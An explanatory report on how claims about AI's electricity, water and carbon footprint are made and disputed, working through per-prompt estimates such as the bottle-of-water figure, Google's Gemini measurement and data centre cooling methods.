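# The politics of claims about AI's electricity, water and carbon use

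## What is counted and what makes a claim political

A data centre is a building or campus full of servers, the computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) need data centres to create their models and run them for users, and since the early 2020s they have been building new ones quickly. Data centres use a great deal of electricity. Many also use water for cooling, and many of the power plants that supply them emit greenhouse gases. A footprint claim is a statement about the size of AI's electricity use, water use or carbon emissions, such as that one question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water, or that AI accounts for very little of the world's electricity use.

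People now dispute such claims well outside engineering. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 communities across the United States were opposing new data centres over their power demands, water use and effect on property values, and that the backlash had become a political issue. Press coverage also grew. In *Estimating data center water use*, Masanet (2026) counted English-language news items that mention data centres and water use, and found about 8,000 in 2021, more than 24,000 in 2025 and more than 50,000 in the first half of 2026.

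The count is rough because Masanet, an engineer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, searched a news database for the relevant words anywhere in a document and did not check whether each hit was on the subject. A story about a flood at a data centre could count, and so could a press release. The number of hits therefore means little, but the growth is harder to dismiss, because irrelevant hits would have had to multiply just as fast to explain it. Research grew in a similar way. Nine in ten of the 31 large-scale studies of data centre water use that Masanet found date from 2023 or later. He suspects that the coverage and the studies each lead to more of the other.

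### Electricity, heat and water

Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. Air or liquid carries the heat away from the servers, often to a chiller (a large refrigeration machine), and other equipment releases it outdoors. Most of the water loss happens at this outdoor stage. In a cooling tower, warm water falls through moving air and part of it evaporates, carrying heat away. A dry cooler blows air across sealed pipes, so no water evaporates, but it has usually needed more electricity to do the same job. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites company disclosures that water-cooled data centres can use 25 to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. A site advertised as needing almost no water may therefore use more electricity. Masanet expects the trade-off to weaken as newer AI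 servers tolerate warmer coolant, which would let dry coolers work efficiently in many climates.

Data centres run websites, business software, social media and streaming video as well as AI, and most of their machines are still ordinary servers. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) that 30.9 million servers were running in US data centres in 2024. Only 4.2 million of them had accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI work. But AI's share of servers understates its share of electricity use, because an accelerated server draws far more power than an ordinary one. In the researchers' main forecast for 2030, AI servers make up nearly 40% of all servers and use 55% of all data centre electricity. Adding the cooling for those servers, at the ratio they assume for AI sites, would bring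 AI's share of electricity to roughly 62%.

Blaming AI for everything that data centres use today greatly overstates its part, but the claim that AI is behind most of the expected growth has much better support. The boundary between AI and other computing is also unclear in places, partly because of how companies describe their services. In *A new water infrastructure project is increasing water security in Oregon*, Townsend (2025), Google's head of infrastructure strategy, listed Maps and YouTube among the "AI-powered technologies" that the company's Oregon data centres deliver, a description under which almost everything Google does would count as AI.

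AI computing consists of training, which makes a model by running huge amounts of data through it, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35% of the power drawn by AI servers in 2024 and will take about 20% in 2030. On those figures, an argument based on the energy used to train one famous model concerns a shrinking share of the power AI servers use.

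### Units and ratios

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total it uses over a period, measured in watt-hours. A 1,000-watt microwave oven that runs for six minutes uses 100 watt-hours.

A building's requested power capacity and its actual electricity use are easy to confuse. A developer might request a grid connection of 100 megawatts (a megawatt is a million watts). At full capacity all year, the site would use 876,000 megawatt-hours. But Smith and colleagues estimate that such connections use, on average, around half of the capacity requested, partly because operators want spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. A reporter who multiplied the request by the hours in a year would therefore publish a figure about double the average site's actual use.

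Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that its computing equipment uses. Smith and colleagues put the US average for 2024 at 1.45, which means that each kilowatt-hour of computing comes with another 0.45 for cooling and other overhead. Google reports an average of 1.09 for its own data centres in 2025.

PUE is a ratio, so it can be good even while consumption rises rapidly. Axios's *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (June 2026) reported that Google's data centres were becoming more efficient while the company's electricity use, water use and emissions all reached record highs. Google's defenders can cite the efficiency gains and its critics the totals, and both will be using accurate figures.

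Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water used on site for each kilowatt-hour that the computing equipment uses. Han and colleagues assembled twelve large operators' values for 2024, which ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 litres. Because the highest value is more than twenty times the lowest, applying one "typical" value to a particular building is close to guesswork.

Direct water use, which WUE covers, happens at the data centre. Indirect use happens where its electricity is generated, mostly through power plant cooling and evaporation from reservoirs behind dams. Analysts estimate it with the energy water intensity factor (EWIF), the litres of water used to generate each kilowatt-hour. Masanet shows most types of power plant consuming between zero and five litres per kilowatt-hour, with hydropower sometimes far higher under certain accounting rules.

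Including indirect use can increase a claimed figure tenfold. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts the direct consumption of US data centres at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year, and cites an estimate of 211 billion gallons for the water consumed in generating their electricity in 2023. (A US gallon is about 3.8 litres.) A full account should include both, but adding them together hides a difference in the kind of water used. The direct water is mostly treated drinking water and, as Han and colleagues point out, most of the indirect water is not. For a town worried about its drinking water, the direct figure therefore matters most.

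Water withdrawal is the water taken from a source, and consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. Han and colleagues estimate that data centres evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with about 12% for other users of public water systems. Most household water goes down a drain and returns through a treatment plant.

Around Washington, DC, which borders the world's densest cluster of data centres, the data centres' share of water use depends heavily on whether one counts withdrawals or consumption. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they account for 1% of withdrawals but 9% of annual consumption, and up to 12% in summer.

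Careful authors make this mistake too. Akinade and colleagues express the water that data centres evaporate as a number of households, but they divide by all the water a household uses, most of which is returned. Masanet warns against this kind of comparison. Dividing by only the water that a household doesn't return would give many more households, so the mistake makes the data centres' water consumption look smaller.

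Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A server that uses 10 kilowatt-hours causes 4 kilograms of emissions on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but 1 kilogram on a grid that emits 100 grams.

### Four scales

People make footprint claims about a single prompt (one request to a chatbot), a facility, a country, or the world. A figure for one scale can be of little use at another. An Irish grid planner, for example, can't use the global share of electricity that goes to data centres, even if "under 2%" is a fair figure for the world. Masanet cites an estimate that data centres of all kinds used 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025. Smith and colleagues put the share in the United States at 4.7% in 2024, and Akinade and colleagues put Ireland's at 22% of metered electricity in the same year.

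The contrast is sharper for water, because cities cannot easily pipe it in from far away. Google has run data centres since 2006 in The Dalles, an Oregon city of about 16,200 people. April Ehrlich of Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB) found that Google's share of the city's water rose from 12% in 2012 to a third in 2024 (Ehrlich (2026), *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more*). City officials publicly criticised the investigation, which also examined a plan to enlarge the city's reservoir, but OPB stood by its reporting (Ehrlich (2026), *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate*).

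The share is consistent with Google's own reporting. Akinade and colleagues cite Google's environmental report for its withdrawal at The Dalles in 2024, which was 4.78 million litres (about 1.26 million gallons) a day. Ehrlich's article implies that the whole city averaged slightly more than 3.88 million gallons a day that year, which puts Google's share at a little under a third.

Nationally, Han and colleagues project that data centres will account for 0.6 to 1.1% of withdrawals by US public water systems in 2030. An industry spokesman who says "about one per cent" can therefore cite a serious projection. But the same statement misleads residents of The Dalles if it is offered as a reason not to worry, because it is a national figure.

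An activist who applies the figure from The Dalles to Hillsboro, a much larger city in the same state, will also mislead people. The City of Hillsboro's *Data Center Water Use in Hillsboro* (2026) puts data centres' share of the city's water demand at about 1.76% in 2025. The figure from The Dalles, a third of that city's water, is also a poor guide to how much water a prompt uses, because the site serves YouTube and Maps as well.

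Even when the scale is fixed, the answer depends on the denominator. Akinade and colleagues compared the water that individual facilities evaporate on their peak day with the amount the local utility can deliver. Across ten US sites, the result ranged from 0.2% in Henderson, Nevada, to 134% at a Meta campus in Lebanon, Indiana. The Lebanon figure relies on a modelled peak and the utility's present capacity. The same demand is about 25% of the new supply planned for that development zone.

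The best-known claim about a single prompt is that it uses a bottle of water. In *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?*, an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Bateman and Masley (2026) discuss why this claim has lasted. Andy Masley, an independent writer who thinks worry about personal chatbot use is misplaced, says that the researcher behind the statistic no longer agrees with it and that current models probably use about thirty times less water per prompt. He estimates that a person would need 200 to 1,000 prompts to raise their own emissions and water use by 1%. If he is right, that settles whether individuals should feel guilty about their use, but not how a gigawatt data center campus affects the county around it. People on both sides regularly use evidence about one of these questions to answer the other.

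### When a claim is political

A claim is politicized when people choose or believe it more because of their political side than because of its evidence. Politicization concerns how people treat a number, so readers can't detect it from the number alone, but they can check for three signs.

One way a claim becomes political is through selection, when people pick the figures that suit a position they already hold. They have a wide range to choose from. Using assumptions that appear in published studies, Masanet built two estimates of US data centre water consumption in 2030 that differ about 24-fold. A single convenient choice is weak evidence of this kind of selection, since honest analysts disagree too. A better test is whether the same speaker, over time, switches from national shares to local ones, or from withdrawal to consumption, whenever the first measure stops supporting their position.

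*Data Centers Are Hogging This Town's Water*, an article from the environmental campaign group Sierra Club, cites "recent reports" that Google uses 40% of the water supply in The Dalles. Oregon Public Broadcasting found that it used a third. The Sierra Club may have selected the higher figure, or the 40% may be more recent, since Google added another building in 2025.

Belief that follows party is easier to measure, because pollsters can ask Democrats and Republicans the same factual question and compare the answers. A gap alone doesn't show that party is the reason, since Democrats and Republicans also differ in age, education and where they live, and any of these might explain it. The evidence is stronger if the gap remains between otherwise similar people, or if it opens after party leaders take a position.

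Double standards are harder to detect. Someone who rejects a high estimate because it relies on guesses about undisclosed equipment, but repeats a company's low figure published without any method, is judging the evidence by its conclusion. So is an opponent of data centres who does the reverse. Researchers can test for this by showing people two studies with identical methods and opposite results, and asking them to rate the quality of each.

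A claim can show any of these signs and still be true. Campaigners have a motive to repeat that Google takes a third of the water in The Dalles, and many would no doubt do so without checking, but Google's own numbers support it. People also make errors without political motives. According to Masley, the researcher who produced the bottle-of-water figure thought it was a reasonable estimate at the time. It went wrong because outsiders knew too little about the models then in use, and because the models have since changed.

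## Electricity and water per prompt

Published figures for the electricity behind one chatbot prompt range from 0.1 to 140 watt-hours, and much of that spread comes from differences in method. Some analysts divide a service's total energy use by the number of requests it answers. Others calculate the energy from the size of the model and the speed of the chips that run it. A third method is to measure the machines directly while they serve real users, but only the company that runs the service can do this. Analysts nearly always calculate water use by multiplying one of these energy figures by litres of water per kilowatt-hour, so an energy figure that is ten times too high makes the water figure ten times too high.

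### From 3 watt-hours to 0.3

The average electricity use per message is a service's total electricity use divided by the number of messages it answers. A service that draws 12.5 megawatts around the clock uses 300 megawatt-hours a day, so if it answers a billion messages a day, each one takes an average of 0.3 watt-hours. But AI companies rarely publish how much power their chatbots draw, so outsiders usually also have to estimate the number and type of machines running them.

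In 2023, the researcher Alex de Vries estimated in the journal Joule that a ChatGPT request used about 3 watt-hours of electricity. Researchers and news outlets have repeated the figure since, often as "ten times a Google search". De Vries took an estimate by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis of the computing that ChatGPT needed and converted it to electricity by assuming the servers ran at maximum power. SemiAnalysis had assumed that a typical request involved 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word, so the assumed reply was about 1,500 words long, far longer than most people get from a chatbot.

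In February 2025 Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, redid the estimate for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* The calculation has four steps.

1. To generate one token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations for each active parameter. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and many models use only some of them for any one token. Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters, which gives 200 billion operations per token.
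2. A reply of 500 tokens, or roughly 400 words, therefore takes 100 trillion operations.
3. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second, so at full speed it would need about 0.1 seconds. Chips that serve chatbots run far below full speed. Epoch AI assumed 10%, which raises the time to about one second.
4. An H100, together with its share of the server and the building's overhead, can draw 1,500 watts. Epoch AI assumed 70% of that, or 1,050 watts. One second at 1,050 watts is 1,050 watt-seconds, and dividing by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives 0.29 watt-hours.

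Most of these inputs are guesses, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o. The result scales with each assumption, so halving the reply length halves the energy, while halving the chip utilisation doubles it. Epoch AI says that other assumptions could bring the result down to 0.1 watt-hours or up to between 1 and 4, a range that includes de Vries's figure. A result of 3 watt-hours is therefore possible, but it requires assuming an unusual conversation. De Vries's figure is based on four times as much output and 1.75 times as many parameters, which alone would make the result seven times higher.

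Longer inputs also take more electricity to process. Epoch AI estimates 2.5 watt-hours for a prompt that includes a long magazine article and almost 40 for one that includes 200 pages of text.

### Google's measurement of Gemini

Researchers outside the companies can download open models and measure their energy use on their own machines. The results depend heavily on how busy the machines are, because one chip can work on many requests at once. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the energy per reply fell about 3.5-fold when the chip handled 64 requests together instead of 4. In an early measurement, BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, used 4 watt-hours per request, but that system processed requests one at a time. According to research cited in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), such benchmarks overstate the energy use of commercial services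 by 4 to 20 times.

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured Google's own machines while they answered users of the Gemini app in May 2025. They recorded the power used by the machines assigned to Gemini's models, including the supporting models that rank and route prompts. They added the power used by idle machines kept ready for surges in demand and the overhead of the buildings, then divided the total by the number of prompts. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, consumed 0.26 millilitres of water and caused 0.03 grams of greenhouse gas emissions.

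The AI chips took 0.14 of the 0.24 watt-hours. The ordinary processors and memory beside them took 0.06, and idle machines and building overhead took about 0.02 each. The researchers also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 watt-hours, to match what outside benchmarks usually count. It covers only the active AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. A company could have published that figure, which is 2.4 times lower, without stating anything false, so it counts in Google's favour that it published the higher one.

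Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported as the median the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They preferred a median because a few very long prompts, or prompts to little-used models, would raise a mean. A median is reasonable for describing typical use, but multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give the total energy used. If 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one uses 40, the median is 0.24 watt-hours and the mean is 0.64.

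The same measure fell 33-fold in a year, which implies that the median Gemini prompt used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. That is more than double de Vries's figure, so the high estimates of 2023 and 2024 may have been more reasonable for their time than they look now. Part of the fall may come from how Google defines the median. If Google moved ordinary traffic to a smaller model, that model could end up serving the median prompt, and the reported figure would drop abruptly.

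Google's figure leaves out training. Epoch AI estimates that training a model like GPT-4o takes 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months. Spread over a billion messages a day for nine months, that adds roughly 0.18 watt-hours to each message, more than half of the 0.3 watt-hours used to answer it. The longer a company keeps a model in use, the less training adds per message. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reaches a similar result for a hypothetical corporate customer, attributing 32 to 56% of emissions to training, depending on how many tokens the model produces in its lifetime.

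The carbon figure of 0.03 grams includes credit for the clean power Google has bought. Based on the average mix of Google's local grids, it would be about 0.09 grams.

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, points out that Google's water figure covers only cooling. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the bottle-of-water claim, uses a US average of 3.14 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour generated. At that rate, the power plants would add about 0.75 millilitres, bringing the total to about 1 millilitre, four times what Google published.

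Experts disagree about whether the figure should include indirect water, which is the water used at power plants. Li and colleagues argue that companies should report it, as they already do the emissions from the electricity they buy. Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the energy use of computers for decades, told WIRED in an article republished by Undark (2025) that he increasingly thinks it should be left out, because analysts rarely count it for other industries. Either rule works if both sides of a comparison follow it. Elsworth and colleagues compared figures that followed different rules when they described their 0.26 millilitres as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50. The 50 is the top of Li and colleagues' range and includes indirect water. Li and colleagues' US average for cooling alone, which is the like-for-like comparison, was 2.2 millilitres, or about eight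 times Elsworth and colleagues' figure.

### Altman's figures for ChatGPT

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and 0.000085 gallons of water (about a third of a millilitre). He did not say what an average query is, whether the figures include training, or which machines they cover. Elsworth and colleagues complained that these omissions make it impossible to compare his figures with other estimates.

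Dividing Altman's water figure by his energy figure gives about 0.95 litres per kilowatt-hour. That is an ordinary value for cooling and less than a third of what US power plants consume on average, so he almost certainly left out indirect water, as Google did.

Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours is close to Google's 0.24, Epoch AI's 0.3, and a median of 0.31 that *Where Should Agents Live?* cites for large commercial-scale models. Agreement between different methods is a good reason to accept the order of magnitude for short text exchanges in 2025. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because two of the four figures come from companies that benefit from a low number and hold the data themselves.

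### The bottle of water

To estimate how much water GPT-3 consumed in Microsoft's data centres, Li and colleagues, at the University of California, Riverside, and the University of Texas at Arlington, assumed that a request with up to 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output used 4 watt-hours. The number comes from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, which gave a figure of about 0.4 kilowatt-hours for 100 pages of output without explaining how it was calculated. Goedecke (2024), in *Talking to ChatGPT costs 5ml of water, not 500ml*, objected that 4 watt-hours was the figure for a full page and that most replies are shorter.

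Their formula adds on-site water to water at power plants, where the power plants must also supply the building's overhead:

water = energy × (WUE + PUE × EWIF)

With the US averages, the formula gives 4 watt-hours × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142), or 16.9 millilitres, so a 500-millilitre bottle would cover about 30 requests. The number varied with location, from about 10 requests in Washington State to 70 in Ireland, and the researchers summarised it as a bottle for "roughly 10-50" responses. Power plants accounted for 87% of the water in the US average. A bottle covered fewer requests in Washington because the formula counts evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, and most of that evaporation would happen whether or not a data centre bought the power.

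In September 2024 the Washington Post, working with Shaolei Ren of the Riverside team, reported that writing a 100-word email with the newer GPT-4 took 519 millilitres of water. The article's opening, reproduced in Water Education Foundation's *How much energy can AI use?*, said the exact burden was "nearly impossible to quantify". The figure was about 30 times the water per request in the GPT-3 study, and nearly all of the increase came from the assumed energy use, which rose from 4 watt-hours to 140.

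The paper's US averages for cooling and power generation reproduce the Post's result. They add up to 3.69 litres per kilowatt-hour (0.55 + 3.14), so 140 watt-hours would use 517 millilitres. At the same rate, Epoch AI's figure of 0.3 watt-hours per reply, which already includes the building's overhead, comes to 1.1 millilitres. The bottle would last for about 450 replies, and 0.17 millilitres of each reply's water would evaporate at the data centre. The 100-word email is about a quarter as long as the reply Epoch AI assumed, so it would need about 0.3 millilitres.

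The other estimates can go through the same sum, which removes their differences over what water to count:

| Estimate | Energy per request (Wh) | Water as published (ml) | Water at 3.69 litres per kWh (ml) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Post, GPT-4 | 140 | 519 | 517 |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-3 | 4 | 16.9 | 14.8 |
| De Vries, ChatGPT in 2023 | 3 | none | 11.1 |
| Altman, ChatGPT | 0.34 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
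| Epoch AI, GPT-4o | 0.3 | none | 1.1 |
| Elsworth and colleagues, Gemini | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.9 |

Some of the gap between 140 and 0.3 watt-hours is real, because the original GPT-4 was slower and used more electricity than GPT-4o. But 140 watt-hours was implausible even in 2024. Servers then drew about 10 kilowatts, so generating a single email would have had to occupy an entire server for 50 seconds, as Andy Masley points out in *I might have found the specific way*, a post on the origin of the claim. In practice, these servers handle many requests at once and finish each in seconds.

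*WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* (hauntsaninja, 2025), written by an OpenAI employee, compares the figure of 140 watt-hours per email with OpenAI's prices. The company charged at most $10 for a million tokens from GPT-4o, so a 120-token email cost about an eighth of a cent. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 140 watt-hours would have cost 1.4 cents, more than ten times the selling price. The employee has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The comparison is weaker because it uses GPT-4o's price to test a claim about GPT-4.

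Masley tried to work out where the figure of 140 watt-hours came from. Ren had said on a podcast that he extrapolated from small open models to GPT-4, which was rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters. Masley found that scaling up a measurement of Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, gives about 133 watt-hours. Scaling this way would be a mistake if GPT-4 used only some of its parameters for each token, as reports at the time suggested. But Ren told Sentient, for *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, that the energy estimate came from the mid-2024 version of EcoLogits, a public calculator. The two accounts may be compatible, since EcoLogits also infers closed models' energy use from other data, but only Ren's is first-hand.

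In the same email, Ren called the figure "time-specific, assumption-based" and wrote that it should not describe ChatGPT in general or today's systems. EcoLogits now gives 6.11 millilitres for an email, a little more than a teaspoon. Ren attributes the drop to new methods and data, and considers it broadly consistent with Google's 33-fold efficiency gain. A 33-fold cut to the Post's figure would leave about 16 millilitres, more than twice the EcoLogits estimate. Estimates that include the water used by power plants still differ severalfold, but all are now far less than a bottle.

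### Errors of repetition

The bottle claim lost its conditions as it spread. The Indiana Geological and Water Survey, a state research body, says in the leaflet *The Real Water Cost of Artificial Intelligence* that a single conversation with ChatGPT uses about 16.9 ounces of water, or one plastic bottle, and omits the range of 10 to 50 responses. Crouse (2024), in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle of Water*, traced the Post's figure to *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, but that paper gives 17 millilitres for GPT-3 and no figure for a GPT-4 email. Masley lists articles by Newsweek and Katie Couric Media that still carried the claim in February 2026, after newer models had replaced GPT-4.

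Specialists also make mistakes. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, which offers companies a way to account accurately for emissions from AI, states in a caption that Google reported a 47-fold cut in energy per prompt. Google reported a 33-fold cut in energy and a 47-fold cut in emissions from electricity.

In February 2026, Altman rejected a claim that each ChatGPT query uses 17 gallons of water. He was right to reject the number. Seventeen gallons is about 64 litres, more than 120 times the Post's figure and 200,000 times his own. Someone may have written "gallons" instead of "ounces", since half a litre is 16.9 US fluid ounces, but this is a guess. Altman also dismissed concern about data centres' water use as fake. ISACA, an association of information technology professionals, criticised his remarks for lacking nuance.

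The journalist Karen Hao's bestselling book *Empire of AI* (2025) also contained a unit error. Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's population. Masley argued in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* that the comparison was wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. Hao thanked him and published a correction. Hao (2025) explained that the government document she had relied on gave the town's water use in litres, when the figures were in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres.

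Dividing the town's annual water use by its population would have exposed the problem. The figure was about 5.4 million, for 88,000 residents. If the unit were litres, each person would have used 61 litres a year, or less than a glass a day for drinking, cooking and washing. In cubic metres, the figure works out to about 168 litres per person per day, which is normal for a city.

The corrected comparison is still large. The book reported that Google planned to use 169 litres a second, roughly as much over a year as all the residents use. Masley puts the figure at 22% of the residents' use, which implies that the site would have used far less than Google requested. Google dropped the project after a court told it to reconsider the effect of climate change on the local aquifer.

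The most famous early claim about AI's footprint concerned training. In 2019 Emma Strubell and two colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated that developing one language model could emit as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. The estimate was for an extreme case, in which a computer searched automatically through many possible designs for a model, but people often quoted it as the emissions from training AI in general. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues at Google replied that the real emissions had been 88 times lower. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* attributes the gap to Google's actual chips, building efficiency and electricity supply. As with the bottle, the company used data that only it held to correct, years later, an estimate that outsiders had made from public information.

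### Reasoning models and agents

These figures describe a short question and a direct written answer. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, which are often long, and each token takes energy to generate. *Where Should Agents Live?* compares two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 on the same task, for which the standard version wrote 378 tokens and the reasoning version wrote 6,780. It also cites a finding that generating about 15 times as many tokens took about 13 times as much energy per query. At that ratio, a query that used 0.31 watt-hours would use about 4, slightly more than the de Vries figure that looked outdated for ordinary chat.

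Reasoning raised energy use about 30-fold on average in AI Energy Score, a benchmark of mainly open models, according to *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026). For closed models there are only outside estimates. ZME Science (2025) gave 19.3 watt-hours for a medium-length response from GPT-5 and 1.75 for one from GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is about six times Epoch AI's, so the GPT-5 figure may also be too high, although the elevenfold ratio between them is believable.

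Generating pictures, sound or video instead of text can also change the energy used per prompt by orders of magnitude. Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours doesn't apply to such prompts, because the study covered only text.

The prompt is not a useful unit of measurement for agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps. An agent plans, calls a model repeatedly, uses other software and tries again when something fails. In *Energy per Successful Goal*, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) ran 11,621 goals with eight models on three kinds of hardware. For one goal, a logic problem, the agent failed twice and succeeded on its third attempt, using 487 joules over 21 calls to the model (a watt-hour is 3,600 joules). Reporting the energy per call would give 23 joules, and counting only the successful attempt would give 159.

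One proposed measure divides all the energy used, including that of failed attempts, by the number of goals the system achieved correctly. It differs most from energy per completed goal for systems that finish without succeeding. One model tested completed all 30 goals but got none right, so its energy per completed goal looked reasonable, while its energy per successful goal could not be calculated. Ranking models by success changed the preferred model in 6 of 14 cases.

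The researchers compared an agent with a single call to the same model 45 times, and the agent used between 0.04 and 51 times as much energy per correct result. It used less in only four comparisons, all on a calculation that it handed to a calculator and that the single call usually got wrong. An agent that uses ten times the energy per attempted goal can use less per correct result only where the single call fails more than 90% of the time. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) summarises related work by Panigrahy and Tyagi as showing that agents use about four times as much energy, but an average is of little use for any particular job when the ratios vary this widely. The tests used fairly small models on fairly small machines, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute energy figures.

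There is little evidence on how much energy large commercial agents use. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, a review from November 2026, describes the energy consumption of agents as "largely unexplored".

Accountants have begun to count tokens instead of prompts. Companies already see tokens on their bills, and the number of tokens, unlike the number of prompts, rises when an agent works for longer. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes default values that Llopis-Garcia reports as 0.32 watt-hours per thousand input tokens and 0.96 per thousand output tokens, plus 10% for overhead. With those values, a 500-token answer to a short question takes about 0.5 watt-hours. An agent that reads a million tokens of computer code takes about 350 watt-hours for the reading alone, though a system that stores and reuses text it has already processed would need much less.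 No major provider publishes its energy use per token, and Llopis-Garcia has not been able to test his method against metered electricity.

His two worked examples show how widely emissions from AI use now vary between users. He puts a 200-person firm at 8.5 kilograms a year, or about 43 grams per person. Fifty software developers who use coding agents cause 2.1 tonnes with a mid-sized model, or 42 kilograms each, about a thousand times as much per person. With a top model, they cause four times that amount. A per-prompt figure is still a fair measure for someone who asks a chatbot a few short questions a day, whose footprint is trivial, but it is nearly meaningless for the developers.

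### From one prompt to the total

AI's total electricity use depends on the number of prompts and on what else the machines do. A billion short messages a day need only 12.5 megawatts on Epoch AI's figure, and ten billion would need 125, an eighth of what a single one-gigawatt campus draws. Short text chats therefore cannot explain the size of the data centres that companies are building. The low figure per prompt is good evidence that chatting uses little electricity, but it can't be safely extended to training, agents, video and the AI features inside other products.

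Even for chat alone, the totals sound large or small depending on the comparison. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham et al., 2025) estimated that GPT-4o would evaporate 1.3 to 1.6 billion litres of water in 2025 and emit 138,000 to 163,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The paper equates the water to the yearly drinking needs of 1.2 million people. That is correct at about three litres a day each, but people use far more water for washing and flushing than for drinking. The estimated water use is also less than half that of the Google data centre that consumed the most water in 2024, in Iowa.

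Efficiency gains do not determine total electricity use either. If the energy per prompt falls 33-fold, total use still rises when the number of prompts, or the work behind each one, grows by more than that. Lower prices also encourage people to use AI for jobs that would once have cost too much. Panigrahy and colleagues give the example of Uber, whose price per token halved in a year while its token use grew by 450%. At those rates, its spending would have risen to 2.75 times the earlier level, and the company used up its annual AI budget within months.

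## Water use of data centres

Two data centres that do the same computing can use very different amounts of water, because not all cooling systems evaporate water and some power plants use far more water than others.

### From the chip to the outside air

Heat usually leaves a large data centre through three separate loops. In the conventional design that Masanet describes, air or liquid flows past the chips and carries their heat to a heat exchanger. There the heat passes into a loop of chilled water, which carries it to a chiller. The chiller transfers the heat to an outdoor loop, whose water carries it to a cooling tower. Some of that water evaporates in the tower, and the rest returns to the chiller.

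Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators have to drain some of the cooling tower's water regularly and replace it. The drained water counts towards withdrawal but not consumption. Smaller amounts evaporate from humidifiers, which prevent static electricity in the server rooms. Some operators also spray water into the incoming air to cool it.

In cool weather, many sites can switch the chiller off. Warmer coolant lets them do this for more of the year. If liquid can enter the servers at 45°C, a dry cooler can provide all the cooling until the outside air reaches about 40°C.

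### Closed loops and dry cooling

A closed loop holds a fixed amount of fluid that circulates continuously. The chilled-water loop is always closed, even in a building whose cooling towers evaporate millions of litres of water. A company can therefore describe its cooling as closed-loop even if it uses a lot of water.

Masanet estimates that filling the loops at a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment takes 468,000 to 1.5 million litres, about as much as three to eight US homes use indoors in a year. None of the 31 studies he reviewed counted this water, but the omission hardly matters. If the same site ran at full power and evaporated one litre per kilowatt-hour, it would lose 100,000 litres an hour, so the entire fill equals 5 to 15 hours of evaporation. "Almost no water" is a fair description of a site where the outdoor loop is also closed and dry.

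Some closed outdoor cooling equipment does evaporate water. Closed-circuit cooling towers spray water over sealed pipes, and some dry coolers spray it into the air on hot days. Han and colleagues describe an Indiana campus, apparently Meta's in Lebanon, whose closed-loop system recirculates the same water. The company has still secured 8 million gallons of water a day for the hottest weather.

Microsoft's chief executive said in June 2026 that a state-of-the-art data centre uses about as much water in a year as a restaurant, according to Sameer Shah's *Improving “water efficiency” of data centres is a red herring* in Water Alternatives. That is plausible for a site with fully dry cooling, but it leaves out the water consumed by the power plants that supply it. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (Talukder, Bin Rahim and colleagues, 2026) puts the average consumption of US power plants, excluding hydropower,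 at up to 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, generating the electricity for 100 megawatts of computing running all year with a PUE of 1.1 would consume about 1.7 billion litres. Generating a restaurant's electricity also consumes water, but far less.

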